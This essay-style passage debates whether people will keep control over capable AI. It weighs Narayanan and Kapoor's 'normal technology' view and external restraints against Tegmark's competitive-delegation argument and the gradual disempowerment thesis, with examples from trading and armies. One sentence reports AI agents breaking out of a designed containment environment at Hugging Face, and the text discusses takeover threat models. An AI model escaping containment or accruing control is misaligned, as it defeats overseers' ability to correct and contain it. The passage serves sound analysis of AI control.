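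Gorillas didn't design humans, never had a chance to test them and couldn't have cut off their food supply. This large difference from the human position with AI is the main reason to think the gorilla comparison is too gloomy. But an AI has no rights, no wages and nowhere else to go, so it is closer to a slave than an employee. Even slaves can gain power once their masters have armed them, as the Mamluks did in Egypt.

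The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both comparisons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", and they don't think it is accurate or useful to see it as a humanlike intelligence. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control. They expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI.

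Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) is the strongest modern version of the sceptical view, and it doesn't depend on what clever people want. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. They argue that a system's power, unlike its capability, depends on how people design the environment it works in, and that people can change that design. They think Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mixes the two in his description of "powerful AI", which begins with things an AI can do, such as proving theorems and writing novels, and moves on to things people would have to let it do, such as ordering materials and directing experiments.

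Narayanan and Kapoor give medical research as one example. A very capable AI might design better drug trials than any doctor, but to replace medical researchers it would have to run large experiments on people. They say society shouldn't and won't allow such experiments, so the AI couldn't do the job however capable it became.

LeCun's argument needs engineers to give AI the right temperament. Narayanan and Kapoor improve on it by relying instead on external restraints, such as permissions, audits and laws. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that many limits on AI's power are and should be outside the systems, so that an AI can't remove them just by improving its own design.

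But capability and power are not as separate as their definitions suggest. A physicist who can break bank encryption has gained power that nobody gave her. The agents that got into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working in an environment that people had designed to contain them, but the design wasn't good enough. An environment's security depends partly on how capable the system inside it is, just as a fence that holds sheep may not hold goats. People can still choose how to contain AI systems, but they have to improve the containment each time the systems become more capable.

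Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far ahead they look. Their essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's but without superintelligence, which they call "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They say they don't know what comes after that world. A later talk on their website, *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. LeCun's claim is about machines that outdo people at everything, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't address much of what he needs to defend.

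*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention, but accepts that safety-critical industries adopt new technology slowly. This is mostly an objection to the word "normal". Electricity changed nearly everything about daily life without making decisions of its own, and AI could change as much while people kept control of it.

They give two reasons to expect that people will keep control. Businesses have strong incentives not to use AI without adequate oversight, because mistakes are expensive, and governments can strengthen those incentives with regulation. They say this has already happened in areas such as self-driving cars. These are good reasons to expect caution while AI makes obvious and costly mistakes, but weaker ones once it usually makes better decisions than the person overseeing it.

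### Power that people hand over

According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan described in an interview a foreseeable future in which chief executives could defer to AI on most or all of the important decisions in running a company. Such an executive would keep formal authority and could overrule the AI at any time, but he would have little reason to if its advice had been better than his own judgement for years.

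Max Tegmark thinks competition would leave human leaders little choice but to hand control to AI, because firms that keep people in charge would lose out to those that don't. He told Griffiths in 2023 that countries that chose not to have AI governments would lose out too. He called this the most obvious way for AI to wipe people out, and said it was "remarkably little discussed".

Decisions could pass from people to machines even if LeCun's claim about motives is entirely true. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of an industry lets AI decide everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other half keeps people in charge of the big decisions and grows by 5%. The firms that delegate would have 72% of the business after 20 years and 91% after 50, although no AI in this example wants power and no owner has lost a struggle with one.

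The result changes if delegation is risky. If bad AI decisions bankrupt about 4.5% of the delegating firms every year, the two halves grow at the same rate, and if they bankrupt more, the cautious half grows faster. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about business incentives as long as AI makes enough expensive mistakes. But bankruptcy only discourages mistakes that hurt the firm itself, so a firm whose AI harms other people would keep growing until a court or a government stepped in.

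The stock market has already gone through something like this. Trading firms let software decide when to buy and sell because people are too slow. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent out a flood of unintended orders and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. A rival soon took the company over. Other firms presumably tested their software more carefully afterwards, but they didn't go back to human traders, because trading more slowly would have lost them money every day, not just when software failed.

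People have kept some control over the market as a whole. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading made the fall worse. Regulators then introduced rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Because these pauses apply to every firm, no firm loses business to its competitors, as it would if it paused alone. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can withhold power from capable systems, provided that someone has authority over all the competitors.

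*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI did most of the work, citizens could still vote and customers could still choose, but they would have lost much of their leverage. Some governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes already take rather little notice of their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

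Kulveit and colleagues describe a trend that might take decades, and people could notice it and respond. They could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, or require human approval for certain decisions. British law already requires every company to have at least one human director. Under such a rule, a person has to sign the documents but may not understand them.

So far, people have handed AI much more of the work than of the big decisions. Anthropic's engineers direct and review the code that Claude writes, and people at OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Both facts fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that human jobs will increasingly consist of controlling AI. They also fit the early stages of Tegmark's forecast, because a firm that delegated decisions gradually would begin with the small ones. The forecasts differ about what happens when human review slows a firm down without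 catching many mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms or regulators to keep the reviewers, while Tegmark expects competition to remove them.

Armies are the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If one side's drones can choose a target in a second and the other side's must wait a minute for an officer's approval, the wait is a serious handicap. No regulator can pause both armies, and compliance with a treaty would be difficult to check, because a drone that waits for approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

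People's ability to take decisions back from AI would depend on which powers and skills they had kept. A manager who has delegated too much to her deputy can read the files, ask colleagues and hire a replacement. A government that had let AI write its budgets for 30 years would still have the legal right to write its own, but the officials who knew how would have retired. It might ask a second AI to check the first, but it would then need a way to decide which to believe if they disagreed.
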